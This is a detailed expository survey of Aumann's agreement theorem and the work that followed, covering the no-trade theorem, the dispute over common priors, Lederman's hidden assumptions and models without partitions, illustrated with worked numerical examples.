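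Let $X$ be Ana's current estimate of some quantity, and let $Y$ be her current estimate of what Ben's estimate of it will be at a certain later time. If $Y$ is greater than $X$, she expects his estimate to be higher than hers. Hanson showed that if it is common knowledge between Ana now and Ben at that later time that $Y$ is at least $X$, then $Y$ must equal $X$.

The proof uses averages over $M$, the group of the meet that contains the true state, as Aumann's does. Over $M$, Ana's estimates have the same average as the quantity itself, and so do Ben's. Her estimates of his estimates have the same average as his estimates. Therefore

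$$\sum_{\omega \in M} P(\omega)\,\bigl(Z(\omega) - X(\omega)\bigr) = 0$$

If the difference is never negative in $M$ and averages zero there, it must be zero everywhere in $M$. Suppose Ana promises to tell Ben truthfully whether she expects his later estimate to be higher than hers. Her answer will be common knowledge between them, so it must be "no". If he asks whether she expects it to be lower, the answer must also be "no".

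She can still privately foresee the direction. In Aumann's example with the states *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, Ana's posterior was 1/2 and she knew that Ben's was 1/3. But if she tells him that his number is lower than hers, he learns that her group is {*a*,*b*}. He can then rule out *c*, so his posterior also becomes 1/2 and they no longer disagree.

If Ben and Ana are rational and share a prior, and Ana answers Ben's "30%" with "70%", her answer already takes account of what he said. A listener who shares their prior and has heard only these two numbers should therefore expect Ben's next answer to be 70% on average. He may well say less, but he may also overshoot and say 80% or 90%. In ordinary arguments, by contrast, people tend to edge towards each other, so most of us would expect Ben to say something in between, perhaps 40%. People also often say "I know you'll still think I'm exaggerating",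 and they are often right. A listener who can predict that Ben will stay below Ana has evidence that the two started from different priors, or that one of them is not reasoning or speaking as the theory assumes.

### Exchanging opinions in the laboratory

Hanson thought his theorem should be easier to test than the earlier ones, though still far from easy. In daily life, nobody knows exactly what evidence and prior each person brought to a conversation, but an experimenter can control the evidence and tell everyone the odds.

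Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page had already run an experiment of this sort. A summary of the group's opinions could replace hearing each one separately, because they had proved in 1986 that a suitable summary, such as the average, is enough for agreement. If a group's members share a prior and their average estimate is common knowledge, their individual estimates must all be the same.

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested a model in which each person starts with some private information and acts on it. Everybody then sees a public statistic that sums up the actions, revises their beliefs and acts again. Perfect Bayesians would continue until they reached common knowledge, by which point they would have pooled all their information. The model was roughly right about how people behaved, but they drew inferences clearly less efficiently than it required and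 pooled only part of their information. *Econometrica* later published a two-page correction by Hanson (1996).

In the model that McKelvey and Page tested, flawless reasoners would have pooled everything they knew, so the participants missed some information that they could have learned from the public statistic. In the example of the dice that added up to nine, by contrast, even flawless reasoners stop early because the numbers they exchange can't reveal the missing evidence. Liang's example shows how participants might miss information. Ben has to notice that Ana has repeated herself, work out what she would have said if her evidence had been different, and trust that she drew the right conclusion from his previous answer. If he doubts her reasoning at any of these steps, he has good reason to give her answers less weight.

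## The dispute over common priors (from 1982)

The agreement theorem and the results about exchanging opinions assume a common prior, but a theorem about trade gave economists a reason to doubt that people have one. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. They show that he has nothing to gain by speculating on it if the other traders reason as well as he does and take his willingness to trade into account.

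Their example is a bet between two people, which we can picture as a bet on a harvest. Ben pays Ana a dollar if the harvest is good, and she pays him a dollar if it is poor. A survey of the fields has produced one of five reports, but Ana and Ben each learn only which group the report falls in. Both know how often each report has accompanied a good or a poor harvest over 100 seasons.

| Report | Good harvests | Poor harvests | Ana's group | Ana's chance of winning | Ben's group | Ben's chance of winning |
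|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1, 2 | 5/9 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1, 2 | 5/9 | 2, 3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3, 4 | 2/3 | 2, 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3, 4 | 2/3 | 4, 5 | 5/9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 1/5 | 4, 5 | 5/9 |

Suppose the survey has produced report 3. Ana and Ben each see a 2/3 chance of winning, so both want to bet. Ana knows that the report is 3 or 4 and that Ben would want to bet after either, so she learns nothing from his willingness and still wants to bet. Ben reasons the same way, so each knows that the other wants to bet.

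The bet falls through if they reason further, starting from the extreme reports. Ben would refuse after report 1, because his chance of winning would be only 1/5. So if Ana's group were {1,2} and Ben accepted, she could infer that the report was 2. Only a quarter of harvests are good after report 2, so she would refuse. In the same way, Ana would refuse after report 5, so Ben would refuse if his group were {4,5}. Ana's actual group is {3,4}, so she can work out that Ben accepts only if the report is 3, when the odds are even. Ben comes to the same conclusion, so neither expects to gain, and if they dislike risk even slightly they won't bet.

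### Why private news should not lead to trade

Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers any number of traders who dislike risk and have made every exchange that would benefit them before each receives some private information. If it is then common knowledge that a further trade is possible and that everyone is willing to make it, nobody expects to gain from it.

To see why, suppose somebody did expect to gain. Let $M$ again be the group of the meet that contains the true state. Because everyone's willingness is common knowledge, every trader would accept the trade in each of their own groups within $M$. Averaging over those groups shows that, before the news, they would all have accepted a contract to make this trade if the state turned out to be in $M$. But they had already made every exchange of that kind. Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who joked that he would never join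 a club that would have him as a member.

The theorem needs slightly less than a common prior. The traders may disagree about how likely a drought is, as long as they agree on how likely each private report would be with a drought and without one. They will have placed their bets on the drought before the reports come in, and the reports give them no reason to bet again.

Prices can still change. Suppose that before the survey, one ticket pays a dollar after a good harvest, another pays a dollar after a poor harvest, and each costs 50 cents. Report 4 is three times as likely before a good harvest as before a poor one. In the equilibrium where prices reveal everything the traders know between them, the ticket prices move to 75 and 25 cents without anybody buying or selling. Earlier economists had thought that a trader with private news could profit if he was too small to affect the price.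 Milgrom and Stokey reply that a trader with news is never too small to affect the price, because the others will treat his offer as news.

According to *Events Concerning Knowledge*, nearly every author on speculative trade begins by observing that it appears to happen even though the no-trade theorem would rule it out, and then changes the standard model in some way to allow it. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, quotes Robert Nau's conclusion that differences in information can't by themselves explain large stock exchanges.

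Busy markets alone don't refute the theorem, because it assumes that people have already made all the trades that serve as insurance, such as a farmer selling his crop in advance to protect himself against a fall in price. Hellman also mentions errors in reasoning, a lack of common knowledge and the cost of exchanging information. But different priors would be enough to explain trade. In an example adapted from Lipman's *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (2003), Ana owns an asset worth either $1 or $2, and neither she nor Ben has any private information. Ana gives the lower value a probability of 2/3 and Ben gives it 1/3, so she expects the asset to be worth about $1.33 and he expects it to be worth about $1.67. Both expect to gain if he buys it for $1.50, and this is common knowledge.

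### Should everyone start from the same prior?

Aumann's case for common priors starts from the idea that two rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. If they disagree now, they should still have agreed before either had learned anything the other hadn't. In 1998 he restated the Harsanyi doctrine as "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted in Lederman).

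The assumption is also useful in proving a theorem that Aumann published in 1987, which Hédoin (2016) explains in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*. In the theorem, each state describes what the players do as well as what they know. If the players share a prior and each always makes the best choice given their information, their choices form a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of choices such that a player who knows only their own part in the combination has no reason to depart from it.

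Suppose Ana and Ben can each yield or insist. If both yield, they get 4 each. If both insist, they get nothing. If only one insists, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Let their common prior give probability 1/3 to each of the three outcomes in which at least one of them yields. When Ana yields, she thinks Ben is equally likely to yield or insist, so she expects 2.5 from either choice. When she insists, she is sure Ben is yielding, so she gets 5 instead of the 4 she would get by yielding. Neither she nor Ben ever has a reason to change, and they get 10/3 each on average. If they chose independently, the only equilibrium in which they used the same strategy would give them 2.5 each on average.

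Without a common prior, Ana and Ben could each be certain that the other would yield. Both would then insist and get nothing, although each had made the best choice given their own beliefs. Many economists have worried that a theory that allows this could explain any behaviour.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists readily accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are. In Savage's theory of rational choice, a person whose choices are consistent acts as if she had a set of probabilities and a *utility function*, which measures how much she values each outcome. Both come from her own choices, so the probabilities would seem to be as personal as the utility function.

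One answer is that probabilities, unlike tastes, can be wrong. If one claim in ten is fraudulent, an adjuster who says one in a hundred has made a mistake, and a long run of cases will show it. But this only gives people a reason to agree after they have seen plenty of evidence. Neither this argument nor Savage's requirement of consistency determines the probability they should start with.

Faruk Gul raised a different objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, which *Econometrica* published in 1998. He considers two interpretations of the model of states and partitions. In the first, the states only describe what people now believe about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on. Suppose Ben wonders whether Ana thinks a painting is genuine. The model needs a state in which she thinks it is a fake, because Ben considers that possible. But there may never have been a time when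 Ana didn't know which opinion she would hold. Her "prior" would then be her opinion at a stage that never existed, so Gul concludes that it has no meaning.

On the second reading, the earlier stage was real. Gul replies that this makes the theory "distinctively non-Bayesian", and that the common prior is then hard to justify, as is the idea that players have probabilities for their own actions. Hellman reports a simpler objection, that nobody can point to a time when everyone had the same information, because from birth each person receives different sensory data and interprets it differently.

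Aumann replied to Gul in his 1998 paper. His sentence about differences in information makes clear what the assumption is meant to express, but not what counts as information. If information includes everything that ever shaped a person, such as a cheerful temperament, then every difference in probability reflects a difference in information, but only by definition. If it means evidence, we still need a reason to think that people with no evidence must all begin with the same probabilities. The sentence also leaves unclear what a prior is for people who never had the same information.

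Hédoin calls Aumann's defence purely formal and finds it hard to say what the assumption means in substance. He proposes understanding it as a claim that people reason symmetrically, which seems close to the shared inductive standards that Lewis relied on. Aumann tried another argument in a 1985 draft but, according to Gilboa, found a flaw in it and left it out of the paper he published in 1987.

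### Looking for a common prior in present beliefs

Some economists answered Gul by restating the assumption without any earlier stage. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, do this using one of Gul's examples. Ana knows whether it will rain. Ben doesn't, and his probability of rain is either 40% or 50%. Whether or not it will rain, Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to hold either opinion. All of this is common knowledge.

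No common prior can produce these beliefs. To match Ana's beliefs, it would have to make "rain, and Ben says 40%" as likely as "rain, and Ben says 50%", and make the two dry states equally likely too. But then Ben's probability of rain would be the same whether he said 40% or 50%.

We can't use Aumann's theorem to detect the problem, because there is no uncertain event for which both Ana's and Ben's probabilities are common knowledge. But we can detect it with a ticket whose value depends on both the weather and Ben's opinion.

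| Weather | Ben's probability of rain | Ticket pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 40% | $0 |
| Rain | 50% | $22 |
| Dry | 40% | $20 |
| Dry | 50% | $2 |

Ana expects the ticket to pay $11 whether she knows that it will rain or knows that it won't. Ben expects it to pay $12 if his probability of rain is 40% (0.6 × $20) or 50% (half of $22 plus half of $2). So it is common knowledge that she values the ticket at $11 and he values it at $12.

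Morris, Yossi Feinberg, and Bonanno and Nehring all proved versions of the general result. When there are finitely many states and nobody rules out the truth, two people's beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no quantity, such as the value of this ticket, for which their expectations are common knowledge and different. Aumann's proof shows that a common prior rules out such a quantity. To prove the converse, we list every prior that could have given Ana her present beliefs and every prior that could have given Ben his. Each list consists of all the weighted averages of that person's possible posteriors. If the two lists have no prior in common, a theorem of geometry guarantees a flat boundary between them, and the boundary gives the payouts of a ticket that the two people value differently.

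Bonanno and Nehring propose interpreting the common prior assumption as the absence of such disagreements. Aumann's 1987 theorem needs more than this if people may be mistaken. Suppose one person knows how to spell "Harsanyi", and the other wrongly believes that they both spell it "Harsaniy". They have no commonly known disagreement, but only because one of them doesn't realise that they disagree. Bonanno and Nehring therefore add two conditions, that nobody is mistaken and that everyone commonly believes this.

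Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, found another test for a common prior that uses only present beliefs. We ask Ana for her expectation of some quantity, then ask Ben what he expects her answer to be, then ask Ana what she expects Ben's answer to be, and so on. The answers always settle to a single number, and that number is common knowledge. If the meet has only one group, a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, we reach the same number whoever we ask first.

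In the earlier example of the die under a cup, suppose the roll is 1 and we ask about "2 or 3". Ana answers 2/3, then 5/9, then about 0.49, and her answers keep falling towards 2/5. If Ben starts, he says 1/2, and the answers again approach 2/5, the average over the rolls from 1 to 5. Each new answer averages the previous person's possible answers. With a common prior, this averaging leaves the overall average unchanged and gradually removes the differences between states.

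Ana and Ben's beliefs about the weather fail this test. Asking only about rain wouldn't show this, because the answers settle at 45% whether we start with Ana or Ben. But if we ask about the event that both it rains and Ben's probability is 40%, the answers settle at 22.5% when we start with Ana and at 20% when we start with Ben. Hellman quotes Klaus Nehring, who finds the test "somewhat opaque" because in the limit it is no longer clear whose expectation it is.

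These results answer Gul's claim that a common prior has no meaning without an earlier stage, but they give no reason to assume that people have one. If having a common prior means having no commonly known disagreement about any quantity, it can't explain why people have no such disagreements. We would have to examine their beliefs to find out whether they have a common prior.

### What a few levels of belief can reveal

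It would be difficult to tell whether people share a common prior by asking them about their beliefs. Lipman proved that assuming a common prior places almost no restriction on any finite number of levels of belief about belief. Suppose that Ana and Ben have different priors over finitely many states, but agree about which states are possible. Then for any number $N$ we can build a model with a common prior that reproduces their opinions, their opinions about each other's opinions, and so on up to level $N$.

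We can do this for the asset worth $1 or $2 by making $2^N$ copies of each possibility and treating every copy as equally likely. For two levels we need four low copies (L1 to L4) and four high copies (H1 to H4).

| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | L1, L2, H1 | L3, L4, H2 | H3, H4 |
| Ben | L1, H1, H2 | L2, H3, H4 | L3, L4 |

Suppose the true state is L1. Ana gives the low value a probability of 2/3 and Ben gives it 1/3, as before. Ana thinks the state could be L1, L2 or H1, and Ben would give 1/3 in all of them, so she knows his opinion. He knows hers for the same reason. This example first differs from the original at the third level. Ana thinks the state may be L2. In L2, Ben would think it might be H3, where Ana would be certain that the asset is worth $2. So she doesn't know that he knows her opinion.

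This difference is enough to stop the sale. When their priors differed, Ana and Ben both expected to gain at $1.50. In the new model, Ana refuses to sell in H3 and H4, and Ben refuses to buy in L3 and L4. If Ben's group were {L2,H3,H4}, Ben would infer from Ana's consent that the state was L2 and the asset was worth only $1, so he would refuse. If Ana's group were {L3,L4,H2}, she would refuse for a similar reason. A deal is therefore possible only in L1 and H1, where the asset is worth $1.50 on average and neither expects to gain.

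Economists already knew that people could agree there were gains from trade if they had different priors, or if they had a common prior but lacked common knowledge. Lipman showed that these are the same result. Someone who asked Ana and Ben what they think the asset is worth, and what each thinks the other thinks, couldn't tell whether they had different priors or different information. Asking more levels of questions wouldn't help, because we could build another model to match those answers too. Only the full infinite series of beliefs determines whether a common prior exists.

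At a finite level, a common prior requires only that the agents agree on what is possible. If Ana is certain both that the value is low and that Ben has ruled this out, no common prior can explain her beliefs.

### Where priors come from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors by asking people to consider how they got their own. If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that you believed this only because an experimenter had altered your brain, you would probably think it irrational to keep the belief. Hanson thinks it may be similarly irrational to be more optimistic than your sister merely because you inherited a different gene.

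In the standard model, everyone's prior is common knowledge, so nobody can be uncertain about which priors people might have had. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier point of view from which a person doesn't yet know which priors nature will assign. The probabilities she would have there are her *pre-prior*. He then imposes a condition that he calls *pre-rationality*. If $q$ is Ana's pre-prior, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the priors that she and Ben receive, then for any event $E$

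$$q(E \mid p_A, p_B) = p_A(E)$$

If Ana starts from her pre-prior and learns who received which prior, she should therefore arrive at the prior she actually has. Different people may have different pre-priors.

Suppose Ana and Ben are siblings. Ana inherited a gene for optimism and gives a new business a 70% chance of success, while Ben inherited a gene for pessimism and gives it 40%. If they had inherited each other's genes, Ana would have said 40%. She accepts the usual rules of inheritance, so she thinks this swap was just as likely whether or not the business was going to succeed. So learning who got which gene shouldn't change the probability of success she would have given before she knew. But pre-rationality requires that probability to become 70% if she learns that she got the gene for optimism and 40% if she learns that Ben did, so she can't satisfy both requirements.

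She could keep her 70% only by believing that she would have been born an optimist mainly in worlds where the business was more likely to succeed, and that Ben's temperament, given hers, had no such connection with the facts. Hanson points out that genetics offers no support for this, and thinks the way children pick up attitudes from adults offers little. Two people who agree that the process affected them symmetrically must therefore have the same prior. He allows that everyone might share an attitude typical of the species, since that would not make their priors differ.

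A critic would reject pre-rationality because Ana never occupied the earlier point of view. Gul's objection to a stage before people had information applies at least as strongly to a stage before they had priors. The critic can also ask why Ana may simply start with a pre-prior but not with a prior. Hanson grants that pre-prior beliefs are counterfactual. He also addresses a related worry, that we learn about genetics only after we are born, by showing that the argument still works if we assume this background knowledge throughout.

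But if Ana rejects the condition, she has to say that the business has a 70% chance while admitting that she would have said 40% if she had happened to inherit different genes, which have nothing to do with the business. Most of us wouldn't accept that from the person who thinks that fleas sing. Still, Hanson's argument is about what priors people ought to have, and they may have different ones anyway.

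### Priors that are nearly the same

In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman shows that if two people's priors are close, any disagreement between them that is common knowledge must be small. He disputes the claim that virtually anything can happen when the agreement theorem's assumption of common priors is dropped.

The priors that matter may not be the ones people actually started with. In Hellman's example, there are eight states and neither person has any information at first. Ana gives states 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each and states 7 and 8 a probability of 1/6 each. Ben gives 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. They disagree openly, since she gives the last four states a total probability of 5/9 and he gives them 3/4. Ana then learns whether the state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8}, and Ben learns whether it is in {1,2,3,4} or {5,6,7,8}. Each now considers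 all the states in the group they have learned equally likely. They would hold these same beliefs if both had started by giving every state a probability of 1/8, so they can no longer have a commonly known disagreement.

Hellman therefore considers all the priors that could have led to each person's present beliefs and picks the closest pair. With two people, his *prior distance* $\delta$ is the largest difference between the two priors in this pair over the probability of any event. In the example with the rain, the closest pair gives the four states in the table, from top to bottom, the following probabilities:

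| | First state | Second state | Third state | Fourth state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5/22 | 5/22 | 6/22 | 6/22 |
| Ben | 4/22 | 6/22 | 6/22 | 6/22 |

So $\delta$ is 1/22. If two people's probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they can't differ by more than $\delta$. When $\delta$ is zero, the two people have a common prior, and the bound becomes Aumann's theorem.

The distance also limits bets. If the best and worst results of a bet differ by $R$ dollars, it can't be common knowledge that both people expect to gain more than $\delta R/2$. The highest and lowest payouts on Ana and Ben's ticket differ by $22, so the limit is 50 cents each. If she sells it to him for $11.50, each expects to gain exactly 50 cents.

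More information never increases the prior distance. If new information keeps letting at least one of the two people distinguish more states, their beliefs must eventually fit a common prior, after a number of steps that doesn't depend on how far apart they started. In the rain example, one step is enough. For instance, if Ana could tell Ben's opinion whenever it was going to rain, a common prior would give probability 2/11 to the first state in the table and 3/11 to each of the others.

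Exact common priors are nevertheless rare. Hellman's 2007 paper finds that when we fix the states and the two people's groups, almost no set of beliefs fits a common prior, unless the number of groups, counting both people's, is one more than the number of states. This is compatible with Lipman's result, even though he can always find a model with a common prior that matches people's beliefs up to any level. The difference is that Lipman can add states, and he treats two situations as close when they match at the lower levels of belief, even if they differ at the higher ones.

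How much a small prior distance matters depends on how much people are willing to stake. Raising the stakes raises what both people can expect to win, so in principle any difference in priors, however small, can support a bet. But Hellman calculates that if $\delta$ is below one in a billion, two people may have to risk billions of dollars for both to expect to gain more than a few pennies.

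## Unstated assumptions in the proof (from 1990)

Some critics use the agreement theorem to argue against common priors. Reasonable people often seem to keep disagreeing after their opinions have become common knowledge, so the critics conclude that these people have different priors. In 1995 Morris called this perhaps the most compelling argument against the common prior assumption. Lederman objected in 2015 that the conclusion doesn't follow, because Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior.

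Lederman found that the proof makes four assumptions missing from Aumann's statement of the theorem. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that each of them updates it by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that everyone learns only truths.

It is much less demanding to assume only that the agents in fact share a prior, update correctly and so on. Ana and Ben may have the same prior even if Ben is unsure what hers is, or is sure but thinks she may be unsure what his is. Aumann argues for common priors on the grounds that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, but this does not show that they know what those beliefs would be.

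The stronger assumptions come from the way economists build the model. Anything that is true in every state of a model is common knowledge in it. Aumann used one prior for all the states, so the agents' prior is common knowledge in his model. Lederman lets the agents' priors vary from state to state, and requires the agents to share a prior and reason correctly only in the state he marks as the actual one.

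### A shared prior that is not common knowledge

We can picture Lederman's first example as two adjusters, Ana and Ben, judging whether a claim is fraudulent. In states 1 to 3, Ben trained at the same college as Ana, and in states 4 to 6 he trained at another. The claim is fraudulent in states 2, 4 and 6. People from Ana's college start by treating all six states as equally likely. People from the other college start by giving state 5 a probability of 4/9 and each of the others 1/9. Ben knows only where he trained. Ana has some evidence about the claim and Ben's training, but she can't tell state 1 from 2, 3 from 4, or 5 from 6.

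| State | Ben's college | Claim | Ana's group | Ana's probability of fraud | Ben's group | Ben's probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's | honest | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Ana's | fraudulent | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Ana's | honest | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | other | fraudulent | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 |
| 5 | other | honest | 5, 6 | 1/2 | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 |
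| 6 | other | fraudulent | 5, 6 | 1/2 | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 |

In states 4 to 6, Ben's probability of fraud is (2/9)/(6/9), which is again 1/3.

Suppose the actual state is 1. Ana and Ben went to the same college, so they have the same prior, and both have updated it correctly. Ana gives fraud a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/3. They would give these same numbers in every state, so the numbers are common knowledge even though they differ.

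Both even know that they share a prior. Ana knows it because Ben went to her college in both states she thinks possible. But Ben doesn't know that she knows it, because he thinks the state may be 3, and in that state she would think it might be 4, where he went to the other college.

In Aumann's proof, we wrote an equation for each of an agent's groups in $M$ and added them up. Here $M$ contains all six states. Let $P$ be the prior from Ana's college, $Q$ the prior from the other one, and $A$ the event that the claim is fraudulent. Ben's two equations are

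$$P(A \cap \{1,2,3\}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,P(\{1,2,3\})$$

$$Q(A \cap \{4,5,6\}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,Q(\{4,5,6\})$$

Both are correct, but they use different priors. The step that adds them fails because the sum isn't the probability of fraud under either prior. If Ben had prior $P$ in every state, he would give fraud a probability of 2/3 in states 4 to 6. His posteriors would then average 1/2 over $M$, as the theorem requires, but they would no longer be common knowledge.

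It might seem that Ana and Ben only needed to establish that they shared a prior. Lederman's second example shows that this wouldn't be enough. Here it is common knowledge that they share a prior, but not which one. There are seven states. Both have prior $P$ in states 1 to 4, and both have prior $Q$ in states 5 to 7. The following priors, for instance, produce the posteriors in his example:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
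|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$, in tenths | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $Q$, in twelfths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Ana's groups are {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7}, and Ben's are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6,7}. The event is {1,3,7}. Ana gives it probability 4/6 in both of her groups, using $P$ in the first and $Q$ in the second. Ben gives it 1/2 in his first group. In his second, he gives it 4/8 if his prior is $P$ and 5/10 if it is $Q$. So it is common knowledge that her posterior is 2/3 and his is 1/2.

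In states 3 to 7, Ben doesn't know his own prior. This is less strange if a prior describes how he would respond to other evidence, since people don't always know how they would respond. One could object that a perfectly rational person could work out the right prior by thought alone. Lederman replies that the right prior may depend on physical laws, which nobody can discover that way. He adds that it may be rational to be unsure of some things that thought alone could settle, such as an unproved conjecture in mathematics.

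### Mistakes that nobody has made

The other three assumptions can fail in a similar way. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a die under a cup is fair. Ana learns whether the roll is at most 3, and Ben learns whether it is at most 2. The event is "1 or 6", and the die shows 1. Ana correctly gives the event a probability of 1/3, and Ben correctly gives it 1/2. If the roll had been 3 or more, Ben should have said 1/4, but he would have mistakenly said 1/2. His posterior is common knowledge because it would be 1/2 whatever the roll. Lederman accepts that this can't happen if the agents' rationality is common knowledge.

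His example for the third assumption is an experiment on eyesight. Clarisse looks from a distance at one of six equally likely rectangles. She can't tell two of them apart if their heights and widths each differ by half a centimetre or less.

| Rectangle shown (cm) | Rectangles that Clarisse thinks possible |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 10 × 10, 10.5 × 10.5 |
| 10 × 11 | 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5 |
| 10.5 × 10.5 | 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5 |
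| 11 × 10.5 | 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10, 11.5 × 11 |
| 11.5 × 10 | 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 |
| 11.5 × 11 | 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 11 |

When she sees the 10 × 10 rectangle, she knows that it isn't 11 × 10.5. But she thinks it may be 10.5 × 10.5, and if it were, she couldn't rule out 11 × 10.5. So she doesn't know that she knows it isn't 11 × 10.5.

The event is that the rectangle is one of the four "outer" ones, which are all except 10.5 × 10.5 and 11 × 10.5. Whatever Clarisse sees, half the rectangles she thinks possible are outer ones, so her posterior is always 1/2. Walter knows how the experiment works but sees nothing, so his posterior is 4/6, or 2/3. The averaging in Aumann's proof fails because the sets of rectangles Clarisse may think possible overlap. Each middle rectangle is in four of these sets and each outer one in only two, so averaging her posteriors gives the middle ones too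 much weight.

Lederman then adds two more equally likely cases, in which Clarisse reads on a card that the rectangle is either 10 × 10 or 10.5 × 10.5. When she has the card, she knows exactly what she knows, but Walter can't tell whether she has seen one. They still disagree, with probabilities of 1/2 and 5/8.

The fourth assumption fails in the simplest example. Ana and Ben start out thinking that a claim is equally likely to be honest or fraudulent. Ana then examines a signature and becomes certain that it is forged and the claim is fraudulent. Ben thinks she would have become certain of this even if the signature had been genuine, so her opinion gives him no reason to change his. They commonly believe that she assigns probability 1 to fraud and he assigns 1/2. If the signature really is forged, neither has a false belief, but they can still disagree because Ben thinks Ana could have been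 wrong.

### Does open disagreement refute uniqueness?

These examples bear on a philosophical dispute over the *uniqueness thesis*, which holds that a body of evidence supports only one fully rational attitude to any claim. On this view, if two jurors have the same evidence and one is more confident than the other that the defendant is guilty, at least one of them is not fully rational. In the Bayesian version that Lederman discusses, there is a single correct prior, and rational people get their probabilities by updating it on their evidence.

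An opponent can use Aumann's theorem to argue against this thesis. If the thesis is true, fully rational people share a prior, so by the theorem they can't disagree once their opinions are common knowledge. But scientists may debate a theory for decades, and jurors may argue over a verdict at the end of a long trial, without agreeing. They know each other's opinions and don't seem irrational, so the opponent concludes that the thesis is false. The same argument also counts against the more modest view that scientists with similar training share a prior about their own subject.

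A defender could reply that these scientists and jurors are irrational. Lederman sets this reply aside because they are supposed to represent the best people can do, and if they aren't rational, it is unclear who is.

A defender could also deny that the disputants have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Lederman finds this reply more promising, since he thinks common knowledge is rarer than people often claim. He sets it aside too, because many researchers think common knowledge is widespread. If this were the only reply, the theorem would still show that the uniqueness thesis conflicts with this standard view. The reply also has trouble with large disagreements. If two jurors share a prior and have posteriors of 40% and 90%, Neeman's limit implies that those posteriors can't be common p-belief for any p above 1/2, so the jurors must be far from common knowledge.

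Lederman answers that the opponent has misstated the theorem. Sharing a prior prevents people from openly disagreeing only if his four further assumptions also hold, and a defender of uniqueness can reject any of them.

This is enough to defeat the argument, but some of the examples explain real disagreements better than others. The ones about priors depend on a coincidence. Suppose the other college gave state 5 a probability of 3/8 and each of the others 1/8. Ben would then say "2/5" in states 4 to 6, so if he says "1/3" in state 1, it becomes common knowledge that he trained with Ana. If Ana then says "1/2", Ben can rule out state 3, because there she would now be certain that the claim was honest. He then moves to 1/2 as well. Lederman admits that these examples feel artificial. He thinks that people are more often unsure about a whole range of possible priors, which would take more complicated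 mathematics to model.

The forged-signature example doesn't depend on a coincidence, because it works for any shared prior that doesn't rule out either possibility. It also resembles real disputes, in which each side often suspects the other of treating a mistaken result as established. Some defenders of uniqueness think that only truths can be evidence, so they would say that Ana would be less than fully rational if the signature were genuine. But if it is forged, they can count both her and Ben as fully rational, although Ben can't be sure that she is.

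### What the proof can do without

In a partition model, agents who don't know something always know that they don't know it. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that the theorem holds without this property, as long as agents know only truths and, when they know something, know that they know it.

*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021; first circulated in 1989) gives an example of people who don't notice their own ignorance. Suppose a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays. If the layer is decaying, scientists detect the rays and work out the cause. If it is sound, there are no rays, but the scientists may not notice this because they never thought to look for any. They then remain unsure whether the layer is decaying, although perfect reasoners would infer from the lack of rays that it is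 sound.

The scientists' groups are {decaying} and {decaying, sound}, which overlap as Clarisse's do. But under Samet's conditions, the overlap between two groups always consists of whole groups. Suppose an agent's posterior for $A$ is $x$ in two overlapping groups, $G$ and $H$, and also in every group inside their overlap. We can then correct for counting the overlap twice:

$$P(A \cap (G \cup H)) = x\,P(G) + x\,P(H) - x\,P(G \cap H) = x\,P(G \cup H)$$

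The average is still $x$, and the rest of Aumann's proof holds. This correction doesn't work for Clarisse. Her first two groups have only the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle in common, but when she sees that rectangle, she thinks four rectangles are possible.

The related result about bets is less robust. We can adapt another of Geanakoplos's examples to a coin hidden under one of three cups, with probabilities of 2/7 for the left, 3/7 for the middle and 2/7 for the right. A red light comes on if the coin isn't under the right cup, and a green light comes on if it isn't under the left. Ana understands what each light means but doesn't notice when one stays off. If only the red light is on, she rules out the right cup and gives the middle one a probability of 3/5. If only the green light is on, she rules out the left cup and again gives the middle one 3/5. If both are on, she is certain that the coin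 is in the middle.

Ana is therefore always willing to bet on the middle cup at even odds, although she wins only three times in seven. Ben, who can't see the lights, is willing to bet against her. It is common knowledge that both expect to gain, even though Ana meets both of Samet's conditions. Her exact probability is sometimes 3/5 and sometimes 1, so it isn't common knowledge, and the example doesn't contradict the agreement theorem.

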